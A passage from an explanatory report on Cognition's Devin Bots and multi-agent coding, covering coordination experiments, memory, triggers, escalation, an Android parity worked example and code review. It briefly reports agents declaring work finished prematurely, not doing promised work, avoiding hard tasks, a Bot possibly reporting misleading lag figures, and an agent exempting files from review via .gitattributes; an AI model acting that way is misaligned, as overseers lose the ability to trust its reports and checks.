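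Taken literally, this rule would forbid the 50-file migration, where many agents change code at once. Cognition had also suggested in March that customers convert a whole codebase's components in parallel batches. The rule is probably best reconciled with these examples by giving each part of the code one writer and having the coordinator make any decision that affects several parts. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Yan's second post, supports this reading. It describes a manager that splits the work among child agents and then combines their results. Cognition dismissed looser networks of agents that negotiate among themselves as "mostly a distraction".

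This design addresses only part of the 2025 argument. The coordinator can read every child session's full record, as Yan wanted, but the agents writing the code don't automatically see one another's. If the database agent discovers the missing country code, that information has to reach the coordinator, which then has to determine that the server and screen agents need it. ZenML reports that in April Cognition still considered this an open problem, along with passing on context without overloading the agent that receives it.

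Both of Cognition's arguments are about context. A single agent doing all the work eventually has too much of it, and several agents may each have too little. Dividing the work should therefore help most when each agent needs to know very little about the others' work. Migrating files from REST to GraphQL comes close to meeting this condition once the agents have a common pattern to follow, but building a new feature that touches the database, the server and the app does not.

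Better models could reduce the problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Cognition also expects training to close some of the gaps, including in its own models.

### What experiments have found

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and SAP, is the most direct test of Yan's argument. The researchers wrote 652 tasks for 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add one feature each to the same program. The two features could always coexist, but they usually required changes to the same code or to code that depended on it. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the program, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and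 ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also gave both features to a single agent.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. In a small trial on 46 apparently easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, four agents should have succeeded on about 47% of tasks, so the agents also seem to have interfered with each other.

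For most models, messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve the success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. One pair agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Assigning files therefore prevents merge conflicts but doesn't stop agents from writing incompatible code. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that didn't.

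Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced its work and the other didn't take it into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a question unanswered. A coordinator that reads both agents' records could catch some of these mistakes, particularly promised code that doesn't exist.

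CooperBench had no coordinator, and the researchers chose features that would overlap. A sensible Bot would give many of those pairs of features to one agent. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a Bot would succeed, but it's good evidence that agents can't fix a bad division of work by talking to each other.

The models are also old by now. The other three were MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3, and Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5 and then 5.5. Newer models would surely complete more of the tasks alone. They might also lose less by working in pairs. The gap between working alone and in pairs was smaller on the easiest tasks than on those of medium difficulty, and a better model finds more tasks easy. This is a guess, and someone would need to repeat the experiment with newer models to test it.

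*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, including teams with a coordinator, in 180 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. None of the four sets of tasks involved programming, so the percentages don't carry over to Devin. The pattern does fit the twelve-package example, where extra agents help with the eight independent packages but not with the chain.

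The closest published comparison to a Bot's work is *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) by Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. It describes how Cursor first let agents of equal rank choose tasks from a shared file. The agents held on to tasks for too long, and 20 of them achieved about as much as two or three. They also avoided difficult work. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which each finished one task without coordinating with the others. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another run, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another.

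Cursor's account shows that a hierarchy can keep many agents busy for weeks, and that it worked better than the arrangement without one. But lines of code only measure activity, and Cursor didn't run a single agent on the same projects for comparison. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the week's work a smaller team could have avoided by having fewer conflicting decisions to repair.

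## Keeping the project going for days or weeks

A project of several weeks doesn't fit in one agent's context the way an afternoon's task can. Suppose the shop spends three weeks extending its saved-addresses feature so that customers can send one order to several addresses. The Bot will start dozens of sessions, and no model can take in the full record of all of them at once. When a session ends, the next agent knows only what the Bot gives it or what it finds in the code. Meanwhile the shop's engineers keep merging their own changes, so by the second Monday part of the original plan describes code that no longer exists. The product manager may also change the requirements, for example by deciding in week two that every address needs its own gift message.

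The more decisions a project depends on, the more likely the Bot is to get at least one wrong. Suppose it has an independent 98% chance of applying each decision correctly. On a one-day task with five decisions, it will get them all right about 90% of the time. On a longer project with 60 decisions, it will do so only about 30% of the time.

Anthropic studied how agents continue work from one session to the next by having Claude build a copy of the company's chat website. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two common failures in this test. Sometimes an agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context, and left a half-finished feature without notes, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, an agent would see that much of the site worked and declare the job finished.

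### Memory

A Bot's memory is the most obvious way to carry information across these gaps. Cognition told Shao that a Bot remembers context across weeks. According to Cognition, ordinary Devin's memory consists of notes, which a process called Dreaming keeps organized. A Bot's memory is refined every night. This used to follow rules Cognition had written for personal memory, but the company recently replaced them with rules written for Bots.

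Notes can become outdated. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to go stale, and a software project changes faster than most people's preferences. In week one, the Bot might correctly note that every order has exactly one address. If that is no longer true in week three but the note is still there, it could mislead every new agent, whereas an agent without the note would have to check the code.

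Tidying the notes can also introduce mistakes. "Don't change the address format until the sale ends" could be shortened to "Don't change the address format", and the Bot would then avoid necessary work for weeks. Anthropic offers developers a similar process that makes such mistakes easier to reverse. It combines existing memories with lessons from up to 100 past sessions and, according to Anthropic, puts the result in a separate store, so a developer can compare the two versions and keep the old one. Teams using a Bot should find out whether they can inspect and undo its nightly changes.

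A shared memory can also let one person's habits affect everyone else's work. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a rival product that prevents this by keeping a separate memory for each colleague, though everyone shares the bot's skills. But if the product manager changes the plan in one chat, that bot may not apply the change when an engineer gives it work in another. The common memory that 芳賀 observed at kickflow seems better for a project, provided that someone corrects bad notes quickly.

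### The repository and the project board

Anthropic used written records to address the failures on its chat website. The first agent listed more than 200 features the site needed and marked them all as failing. It also started a progress log and wrote a script to launch the site. Each later agent read the log and the recent code changes, checked that the site still worked, and chose one feature. It was supposed to mark the feature as passing only after testing it, then save the code and update the log. The next agent could then see which features were still missing, even if the site looked complete.

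A Bot can use the project board as its list of features and the repository as its record of finished work, but the two may not match. If an agent moves a task to "In progress" and its session then ends, everyone may assume someone is still working on it. If the agent doesn't move the task, the Bot may assign it twice. Comparing the board with the running sessions and open pull requests every morning would catch most of these mistakes.

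Important decisions should also go in a file in the repository, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided. People can review changes to this file the way they review code, which makes it more reliable than a note the Bot wrote for itself. If the file and the Bot's memory conflict, the Bot should follow the file.

The file should include failed attempts, or an agent in week three may repeat an experiment that failed in week one. Cognition says Devin can examine past sessions to find out why they failed, and can turn successful ones into playbooks, which are reusable instructions for a type of task.

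### Anthropic's two-week compiler project

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tested how far agents could get with little more than a repository and good tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

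That is about 125 sessions per agent, or nine a day, so the agents couldn't rely on one long conversation to remember the project. A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended, and the new agent worked out what to do from the files. There was no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

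This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler, so that each agent ran into different bugs. A Bot would need to notice when agents are duplicating work and divide it differently, which took a human researcher in this case.

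The compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so a repeat of the project would probably get further.

The project is good evidence that agents can continue useful work across thousands of sessions. It is weaker evidence about a company's software project, where requirements can change, because the definition of the C language stayed the same throughout and the agents had an excellent set of tests. Cursor's runs of one to three weeks, described in the previous section, also had fairly stable goals.

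Cognition hasn't published a comparable record for a Bot. In December, it wrote that a Bot can look after an entire area of a company's software as an engineering team would. It gave three examples, including the latency goal, but didn't say how long the runs lasted or how many times people had to step in. Bots had been public for less than three weeks at the time.

### Reminders, schedules and triggers

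Records don't help unless something starts the next piece of work. A Devin agent can set itself a reminder, for example to check tomorrow whether someone has reviewed a pull request. Cognition (2026) says reminders also work in sessions that an automation started, and that the session shows the reminder's time and a link to it. An agent that forgets to set a reminder may never return to the task. A reminder may also no longer be relevant when it arrives, for example if someone has closed the pull request, so the agent should check the current situation before doing anything.

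A recurring session suits work that repeats at regular intervals. When Cognition introduced the feature, it suggested running a task once and, if it went well, telling Devin to keep doing it. Devin keeps state between runs, so each one continues from the last. That state has to include work waiting for people as well as finished work. Otherwise, if Monday's run opens a pull request to fix a slow database query and nobody reviews it by Tuesday, the live site will still be slow and Tuesday's run could fix the same query again.

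Triggers start work in response to events. Cognition lists Slack and Microsoft Teams messages, GitHub events, updates in the task tracker Linear, and webhooks, which are automatic messages from other software. Whenever someone merges a change to the address code, the shop could have a session start and check that orders with several addresses still work. If that session merges a fix to the same code, it could trigger another session, which might trigger a third. To prevent this loop, the shop could add a condition to the automation that excludes changes made by the Bot's own agents.

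One event can also produce many triggers. *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, Cognition's account of a year spent refining Devin's behavior in Slack, describes an early version that watched whole channels. When people posted a dozen related messages about an unreliable software release, Devin started a dozen sessions, each investigating in its own thread. Cognition fixed this by giving each watched channel a long-running agent with a list of open issues. The agent decides whether each new message describes a new problem, a symptom of a known one, or nothing that needs work. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes the same idea for production alerts, where Devin can link a new alert to an earlier investigation. A Bot needs a similar list because a single broken address field can produce customer complaints, failed tests and error alerts on the same morning.

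### Sleeping and waking

When a Slack conversation goes quiet, Devin's machine goes to sleep and saves a snapshot of its working state. If someone replies, Devin continues with the same files and context, according to Cognition. A Bot's agent can therefore continue its work after waiting two days for an answer, as long as its session isn't too old to resume.

The snapshot can also be out of date by the time the agent resumes. An agent that goes to sleep on Tuesday and wakes on Friday still has Tuesday's copy of the code, and other agents may have changed its test database. Before continuing, it should fetch the latest code, rerun the tests, and check that the task is still necessary. Otherwise, it could spend an hour working on a screen that the team removed on Thursday.

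### Drift and stalled agents

Drift happens when a project moves away from its goal through steps that each seem reasonable. For example, a project might aim to let customers send one order to several addresses. One agent working on this notices that postcode lookup is slow. A second agent speeds it up, a third stores recent results, and a fourth fixes a bug in the stored results. All the pull requests pass their tests, but by week three half the sessions are about postcode lookup, and customers still can't send an order to two addresses.

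The Bot can reduce drift by linking every work package to part of the original goal and rereading that goal each week. A person should also review the list of packages, since a Bot that has misunderstood the goal will probably approve work that doesn't serve it. Cognition hasn't published figures on how often Bots drift.

A stalled agent can be harder to notice. An agent waiting for tests that will never run neither finishes nor asks for help, so it won't wake its coordinator. The coordinator should set a reminder at the start of every long session. People can lose track of sessions too. In November, Cognition replaced its Archive button with "Mark done", which removes a session from the user's sidebar but leaves it running. Someone who clicks it might reasonably assume the work has stopped.

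The Bot itself can stall, for instance because a parent budget has run out. Regular summaries help people notice. If the shop expects one every Friday at 3 p.m. and it doesn't arrive, someone should check the Bot. The summary should list what changed, what is blocked, and what the Bot will do next, because "Everything is on track" doesn't show whether the Bot has done any work.

### How a Bot reaches people

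People can message or call a Bot directly, or add it to a group chat, where an engineer could answer a question about the database and a designer could answer one about the address screen. In November, Cognition also added a "phonebook" to Devin that matches each person's accounts on Slack, GitHub and other services. This should help a Bot notify the right person when the only name it has comes from a code change.

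For longer work, Devin can create a Slack channel for a single session. Cognition says the channel shows whether the agent is working, blocked or done, along with its pull requests and a live record of its actions. Everything people write there goes to the agent. If Devin moves a session from an ordinary thread to its own channel, it stops receiving replies in the old thread. Devin posts a notice about the move, but a colleague who misses it could approve a design in the old thread while the agent keeps waiting.

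If Devin needs several passwords, approvals or network permissions at once, it now groups requests of the same kind in one card so they are easier to answer. The card doesn't necessarily combine requests from different agents, so ten agents could still ask ten people for the same password. The Bot's chat is a better place to collect questions about the whole project because it lasts longer than any agent's session.

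Cognition describes the All Bots page as a canvas that has a card for each Bot and groups each Bot's sessions in folders. A manager with five Bots can use it to find a session without searching through Slack.

### When Devin stays silent

A Bot that comments on everything would soon be as tiring as ten agents that each need an answer. Cognition begins its Slack instructions to Devin with "Silence is your default." It tells Devin that nearly all messages in a channel are for someone else, and that an unnecessary reply is worse than any number of missed ones.

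Cognition found that telling a model to reply only when needed wasn't enough. That instruction doesn't settle close cases, and models trained to answer questions tend to answer. So each time Cognition passes a message from a thread to the model, it adds a short note asking the model to consider whether the person is talking to someone else. The notes don't stay in the session's context, where dozens of copies could distract the model from the conversation.

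The surrounding software also caused unnecessary messages, because it required Devin to report back before going to sleep. Cognition changed this so that Devin can finish in Slack without writing anything, and Devin often uses emoji reactions instead. In watched channels, an eyes emoji appears as soon as Devin picks up a message, before any model has read it, so the emoji confirms only that the message arrived. Devin removes it when it has results to report or decides that no action is needed.

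People can also mute Devin in a thread by writing "stop" or "be quiet". Devin then stops receiving messages from that thread until someone tags it again. This could cause trouble if someone writes "stop" to keep an agent from damaging something, because muting a thread is not the same as stopping the work. The dedicated channels have a separate control for stopping Devin, which is safer in an emergency.

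Cognition reports that people trusted Devin more once it talked less, though it gives no figures. Talking less makes sense in a channel where most messages aren't for Devin. But a Bot responsible for a project also has to speak up when it needs a decision, and if it is silent, people can't tell whether it is working or stuck. The Friday summary is useful partly because the Bot must send it even when it has little to report.

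### What should interrupt a person

A Bot should interrupt someone if harm is growing while it waits and that person can stop the harm. Other questions can go on a list that the team answers once a day. In the meantime, the Bot can work on something else or make a choice that is easy to reverse.

| What happens at 9 p.m. | What the Bot should do |
|---|---|
| The live checkout starts sending orders to the wrong addresses | Call the on-call engineer |
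| A script needs approval to change live customer records | Leave the records alone and ask in the morning |
| Nobody has decided how many addresses an order can have | Make the limit easy to change, start with ten, and add the question to the list |
| Two agents have chosen different names for the same button | Pick one and record it |

The second case is serious but not urgent, because waiting does no harm. The third depends on how much work a wrong choice would waste. Suppose the Bot is 80% sure of its choice, and a mistake would waste three hours of one agent's work. The expected waste is 0.6 agent-hours, so the Bot may as well continue. If six agents would each lose three hours, the expected waste is 3.6 agent-hours, so the Bot should give them other work until someone answers. If there is no other work, it can message someone when the working day begins.

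In Cognition's separate product for handling failures in live software, the agent does more before it interrupts anyone. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Reducto, an early Bots customer, Devin is the first to handle most engineering alerts. It often fixes medium-severity problems, or opens and tests a pull request, before paging an engineer for review. In one case it detected a worrying pattern across several alerts and opened an incident long before Reducto's own production alerts went off. At AngelList, another customer, it handled half of incidents from start to finish. These accounts come from Cognition and don't include how often Devin should have called someone sooner.

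### When two colleagues disagree

Suppose the product manager tells the Bot to allow ten addresses per order. The next day, an engineer tells it to allow three, because large orders are slowing the warehouse system. If they use separate chats, neither may know about the other's instruction. The Bot could follow the latest instruction, and the limit might change each time one of them noticed it and repeated their instruction.

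Cognition has settings for who can instruct a Bot, but it doesn't seem to have published a rule for whose instruction the Bot follows when people disagree. The team should write that rule into the goal. For example, the product manager could decide what customers can do, and the lead engineer could decide what the systems can safely handle. The address limit involves both, so the goal should also name who makes the final decision.

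When instructions conflict, the Bot should pause the affected work, show both instructions to the people who gave them, and tag the person who decides. The other agents can continue. Once that person decides, the Bot should add the decision to the decisions file, correct its memory, and tell every agent whose work depends on it. If the Bot updates only its memory, an agent already running may finish its work using the old instruction.

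## Worked example: an Android app kept in step with an iPhone app

In Shao's example of how Devin Bots work, someone tells a Bot to build an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns it to Devin agents, and updates the Android app as the iPhone app changes. In December, Cognition listed this job among those Bots were already doing, but neither the company nor any customer appears to have published a detailed record of such a project. The steps below are therefore an illustration, using the online shop from earlier sections. Cognition does document the machines and testing tools the agents would use.

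The goal is to keep parity high, where parity is the degree to which the Android app does what the current iPhone app does. This is harder than an ordinary port because any change to the iPhone app may lower parity, even if nobody touches the Android app.

### Listing what the iPhone app does

The Bot's first work package should be a list of the iPhone app's screens and behavior. Suppose the app has 30 screens. An agent can find them all in the code, but the list also has to cover less common situations. For the basket screen, these include an empty basket, a phone with no signal, and an item that sells out while the customer is looking at it. Some of these situations are easier to discover by using the app than by reading the code.

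The agent needs a Mac to run the iPhone app, because Apple's development tools don't run on anything else. Cognition added Macs to Devin's cloud in September. Cognition's *Bringing macOS to Devin* (2026) explains that an app can compile without working properly. Its example is a game that should resume where the player paused it, even after the player has closed the app. An agent has to play, pause, quit and relaunch the game to check this. The shop's agent could fill a basket, close the app and reopen it. If the items are still there, the agent adds this to the list, because customers will expect the same on Android.

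The agent does this in the iOS Simulator, a program that imitates an iPhone on a Mac. People can watch the Simulator live from Devin and use the app, so a designer could check the list without installing anything. Cognition also handles macOS's permission requests in advance, since each one could leave an agent waiting for someone to click. Companies that run Devin outside Cognition's cloud can get Macs from partners such as Namespace, which advertises that repeated builds take less time than a full compile. This would help a Bot that has to rebuild the iPhone app after every change.

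The list should name the exact version of the iPhone app it describes. If the first build takes four weeks and engineers make 12 relevant changes a week, the Android app will be 48 changes behind on the day the agents finish it. Falling behind is probably still better than rewriting the agents' instructions every day. Catching up may take less work than making all 48 changes, because if engineers changed the basket screen five times in those four weeks, the Android app needs only the final version.

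### Writing down the data formats

Both apps will use the same server, so the Bot doesn't have to design a new interface, but it does have to document the existing one, including rules that appear only in the iPhone app's code. For example, the server might send a price of £19.99 as 1999 and the iPhone app might divide it by 100. An Android agent that doesn't know this could write code that displays the price as £1,999. The server might also leave out the country for British addresses and rely on the app to fill it in.

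The Bot should put these rules in one file, with sample replies from the server, before it starts the agents that build screens. Tests for both apps can then use the same samples. If an agent finds one of the formats awkward, it shouldn't just change the server, because the copies of the iPhone app already on customers' phones still use the old format.

### Native Android code or a shared codebase

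Someone also has to decide how much code the two apps will share. The agents can write a separate native Android app in Kotlin, the usual language for Android, but they then have to repeat later changes to the iPhone app in Kotlin. Alternatively, they can use a shared codebase that runs on both kinds of phone.

Skip, an open-source tool, is close to the fully shared option. According to Skip's *One Swift Codebase. Two Native Platforms*, a developer writes the app once in Swift, Apple's programming language, and SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building screens. Skip produces Android screens that use Google's equivalent toolkit, Jetpack Compose, and rebuilds the Android version as the developer works. If this worked for all the shop's code, most iPhone changes would reach Android without a port, and the Bot would mainly have to test them. But an app designed only for iPhones probably uses some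 Apple features that have no direct Android equivalent.

A team can also share the app's logic and keep the screens separate. *Building a Swift Cross-Platform Application* (Mark X, 2026) describes how the app Germ reached Android this way. The shared logic is in Swift, and a thin layer on each platform provides the screens and handles things like notifications and storage. With this design, the shop would write a new discount rule only once but would still have to port each new screen. However, Germ's shared code was mostly new, while the shop would have to rebuild much of an iPhone app that already works, and could break it.

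Shopify is moving in the opposite direction. It used React Native, a framework for building both apps from largely the same code, and is now rewriting its flagship apps separately in Swift and Kotlin. InfoQ's *Shopify Drops React Native for Swift and Kotlin* (2026) reports that the company's head of mobile, Mustafa Ali, reconsidered after AI models improved sharply, and estimated that maintaining native code for each platform was now better value. That is one company's estimate of costs, and it doesn't show how well agents keep two apps in step. Still, it makes native code a more reasonable choice for the shop, because agents reduce the cost of writing everything twice, although the two versions could still behave differently.

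Suppose the shop chooses native Kotlin code. This leaves the iPhone app alone, but gives the Bot the most work to do afterwards.

### The order of the packages

One agent sets up an empty Android app with a login and a list of all 30 screens. Another writes the code that communicates with the server, following the file of data formats. A third then builds one complete screen, such as the product page, and people review it carefully before the Bot starts work on the other screens. If the agent has handled error messages badly, the team has to correct one screen instead of 30.

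The remaining 29 screens can follow that pattern, and agents can build most of them at the same time. But the checkout screens should go to a single agent, because they pass the same order from one screen to the next. The last package tests whole journeys through the app, from finding a shirt to receiving the confirmation.

### Parity tests

A parity test runs the same steps in both apps from the same starting point and compares the results that should match. For example, a test customer could add two £20 shirts to the basket, enter a code for 10% off, close the app, reopen it and pay.

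| What the test examines | Should the apps match? |
|---|---|
| The total after the discount | Yes, £36 in both |
| The basket after reopening the app | Yes, two shirts |
| The order that reaches the server | Yes, apart from the field that names the platform |
| How the customer goes back a screen | No, each app should follow its own platform's habits |
| The choice of payment buttons | No, but the customer should pay the same amount |

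Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel would be a mistake, because the test would fail on every sensible difference between the two apps. An agent trying to make it pass might then make the Android app look like an iPhone app.

The two halves of the test need different machines. Cognition documents an Android emulator (a program that imitates an Android phone) on Devin's Linux machines and the iOS Simulator on its Macs. Cognition also advertises that Devin starts Mac and Linux machines as needed, so a Bot could presumably assign one agent to each half. Both agents would use identical test accounts and save their results in the same format so that an ordinary program could compare them, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to watch two videos.

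An agent can operate the emulator by sending commands through adb, Android's standard device-control tool, or by looking at the screen and tapping as a person would. It can also run tests in Espresso and UI Automator, two common tools for scripting an Android app. Scripts are better for parity tests because they repeat the same steps each time. Tapping through the app helps find problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a label that covers a button. The agent can repeat the tests on several screen sizes and Android versions, and record a video for the person reviewing the change.

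Some tests will fail because of the emulator. Without hardware acceleration, the emulator runs more slowly, and a test may time out even though the app works. If an agent launches the emulator without a window to save resources, scripted tests still work, but the agent can't see the screen to tap it. The Bot should therefore rerun a failed test on a fresh emulator before assigning anyone to fix the app.

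After testing an app, Devin writes down what it learned, including how to build the app and reach the feature under test, and proposes saving these notes as a skill. The skill should save work on hundreds of later ports. Cognition says scripted tests on the emulator don't require physical phones, and this is true for most of the table above. The shop should still try the app on a few real phones before releasing it, because an emulator is a poor guide to how the app performs on a cheap phone with a bad connection.

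### Why ports are easier to check than new software

When an agent ports an existing feature, it can often get the right result for each test by running the original program, whereas someone has to specify those results for a new feature.

Anthropic's compiler project had a similar advantage, because Carlini could use GCC, an established compiler, to narrow a failure down to a smaller group of files. The shop can also narrow down failures by recording what each app sends to the server after every step. If the Android order is wrong and the first difference appears when the customer enters the discount code, the agent can start looking for the bug at that step.

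The iPhone app is a less dependable reference than GCC because it changes every week and some of the changes will be mistakes. A port is also harder to check in places where the two apps should differ. When Cursor's agents moved the company's code from one web framework to another, both versions were for the same platform, so nobody had to decide which differences were correct.

### The sync loop

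Once the Android app has caught up, the Bot can keep it in step with the iPhone app for as long as the shop maintains both. Each time an engineer merges an iPhone change, a trigger alerts the Bot, which reads the change and decides whether it applies to Android. If it does, the Bot assigns the port to an agent, which writes the code, runs the parity tests and opens a pull request. The Bot then reports the result.

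The Bot should keep a record of every iPhone change, linked to the Android pull request or to the reason there isn't one. Otherwise, nobody can later tell a deliberate difference from a change that the Bot missed. Many changes, such as an update to Apple's build tools, won't need a port. Others, such as a crash fix, need some thought, because the fix may not apply to Android but the situation that caused the crash might also cause problems there.

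The Bot also has to decide when to start porting a feature. Engineers sometimes merge a feature weeks before customers can see it, and may change or abandon it in the meantime. Porting it immediately keeps the lag short but may waste work. Small fixes can start immediately, while a large experimental feature can wait until the product manager confirms it will go ahead.

Suppose the shop's engineers merge three changes to the iPhone app on the same day.

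When the iPhone app gets a new order-tracking screen, the Android app needs one too, since customers with either phone want to know where their order is. The Bot checks that the server already provides the tracking data, then gives one agent the iPhone change, the data format and an existing Android screen to follow. The agent builds the Android screen and writes a parity test that checks that the same order has the same status and delivery date in both apps. The Bot reports the port as finished only after someone has merged it and the test passes on the merged code.

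**A delivery countdown on the iPhone's lock screen.** This uses Live Activities, an Apple feature, so an agent can't copy the code. But Android customers have the same need, and an Android notification could show much of the same information. The Bot should ask the product manager whether the shop wants that before marking the change "Apple only", and continue with other work in the meantime. If the answer is no, the Bot records the difference as deliberate and stops counting it as a gap.

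An engineer tidying up the iPhone app's basket code accidentally removed a check, so customers can now use the same discount code twice. If a customer enters a 10% code twice on a £40 basket, the iPhone app charges £32.40 and the Android app charges £36. The parity test fails, although the Android app is correct. If the Bot simply assigns an agent to make the apps match, the agent will copy the bug to Android.

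To avoid this, the Bot needs a reference besides the iPhone app. If the decisions file contains the rule "one discount code per order", the Bot can leave the Android app unchanged and report the fault to the iPhone team. Without a written rule, it can't reliably tell a bug from a new promotion, so it should ask. The test should also store the expected total of £36, so that it shows which app is wrong and not only that they differ.

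### How a backlog grows

The Bot can handle each change sensibly and still fall behind. Suppose engineers merge 20 iPhone changes a week, 12 of which need porting, but only 10 ports are merged. The Bot's weekly report of 10 finished ports looks healthy, but the backlog grows by two a week. If the apps start with matching features, after 26 weeks the Android app is missing 52 of the 312 changes that needed porting, or one in six.

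The delay also grows. The final column assumes that the Bot ports the oldest changes first and ten ports land in each five-day week.

| Weeks since the apps were level | Missing changes | Time to clear the changes ahead of a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 working day |
| 4 | 8 | 4 working days |
| 13 | 26 | 13 working days |
| 26 | 52 | 26 working days |

The shop can detect this by tracking open gaps, which are iPhone changes that should be on Android but aren't. It should also track the lag between merging each iPhone change and merging its port. Average lag can be misleading if it includes only finished ports. A Bot that does the easy ports first could report an average lag of one day while a difficult refund screen remains unported for four months. The shop can spot this by checking the age of the oldest open gap.

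The third measure is the number of failed parity tests, which shows when ports were merged but don't work. It can't replace the other two measures, because every parity test could pass while 52 changes are missing if the only tests are for features the Android app already has.

The best remedy depends on what limits the shop to ten ports a week. If the agents are busy all week, starting more of them may help. If people can review only ten ports a week, more agents will produce more unmerged pull requests. Combining changes could reduce the number of ports, since three adjustments to the same button in one week need only one port.

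Sharing the app's logic between platforms, as Germ does, could also help. Suppose 4 of the 12 weekly changes affect only that logic. Those four would reach Android without a separate port, leaving eight. Since the shop can port ten changes a week, the backlog would shrink by two a week. Clearing 52 old gaps would still take 26 weeks, so it helps to notice the problem early.

### Decisions for people

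Wu described this kind of product to Shao as "self-driving software", but added that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". For the two apps, people make some of those decisions once and others with every release.

Design conventions are mostly of the first kind. A designer has to decide where the Android app should follow Android's conventions and where it should look like the shop's other products. Either choice can be reasonable, and a parity test can't show which is better. If the designer makes these decisions while reviewing the first screen, the Bot can apply them to the rest.

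Payments need human involvement for longer. Apple Pay doesn't work in an Android app, so the shop has to choose a replacement, agree terms with a payment company, and decide how refunds will work. The app stores also have rules on how apps may charge for digital goods, which could affect the shop if it starts selling them. Agents can write the payment code and test it with fake cards, but someone responsible for the shop's money should approve any change to what customers pay or where the money goes.

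A person should also approve each store release, though Devin can do some of the preparation. Cognition documents how to let Devin upload iPhone builds to TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions, using a key for the shop's developer account. A Bot that only maintains the Android app doesn't need this key, even though it has to build and run the iPhone app in the Simulator.

If another Bot does handle iPhone uploads, the shop has to protect the key from code that agents write. GitLab's *Apple App Store Connect* warns that malicious code in the file that controls a project's automatic builds could send the key to an outside server. GitLab can restrict the key to protected branches and tags, the parts of a repository that only approved people can change. An agent could then propose a change to the build file on its own branch, but the build wouldn't have access to the key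 until someone approved the change.

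## Checking and merging the agents' work

When a Devin agent finishes the Android app's order-tracking screen, the code exists only on the agent's machine and still has to be merged into the main codebase. Wu told Shao that Bots run their code through "the same tests". CI normally runs on every pull request, whoever opened it, so a Bot's change should go through at least the tests an engineer's change would. An engineer's change usually also needs a colleague's approval, which Wu's remark doesn't cover, and the customer decides whether a Bot's change needs it too.

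### From the agent's machine to the main codebase

The agent first builds the app, runs the existing tests and writes new ones for the screen. This catches plain mistakes, such as a crash when an order has no delivery date, but not misunderstandings. If the agent mistakes the dispatch date for the delivery date, it will make the same error in the code and the test, and the test will pass. In the 2025 review that WWT reposted, people checked the logic of Devin's unit tests, which test small pieces of code. Models have improved since then, but an agent can still repeat its own misunderstanding in the tests it writes.

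CI reruns the tests on a clean machine, along with the tests for the rest of the app. It can reveal that the screen depends on a file the agent forgot to include, or that the screen breaks the basket. It misses anything nobody wrote a test for. People can also mistake a check that hasn't run for one that has passed. Devin Review used to show all checks as passed even if a required GitHub check hadn't returned a result. According to Cognition, it now shows that check as pending.

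In automated review, a model reads the change and looks for problems. Devin Review labels possible bugs by confidence and also looks for security flaws. According to Cognition's *Introducing Security in Devin Review*, it is meant to find flaws such as a discount that customers can redeem repeatedly, like the one in the shop's iPhone app. On the tracking screen, it might detect that customers can see a stranger's order by changing the order number. It is less likely to detect code that breaks an unwritten business rule.

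Devin Review also skips files that the repository marks as generated by a program, showing how many lines changed without analyzing them. It reads these markings from the pull request's own copy of a settings file called .gitattributes, so an agent could exempt a file from review, perhaps by accident, in the same pull request that changes it. Administrators can also exclude pull requests from automatic review, and an exclusion overrides every other rule.

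If the session that opened the pull request is still running, Devin Review sends its findings to that session first. With Auto-fix on, Devin fixes what it can, and only the remaining bugs appear as review comments. A pull request without review comments may therefore have had bugs that Devin already fixed. A status comment lists these fixes, which can help a reviewer decide how closely to read the change.

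The agent can also try the screen in a running app and record a video. This catches problems that are hard to see in code, such as a button that covers the delivery date. Devin now also offers this test in sessions started by an automation, which used to skip it. OpenAI quotes Silas Alberti, a research executive at Cognition, as saying that GPT-6 Astra made Devin's test videos "noticeably easier to follow". But a video shows only the cases the agent tried, so if it tracks a parcel that arrived on time, nobody sees how the screen shows a lost one. The instructions should list the cases to record.

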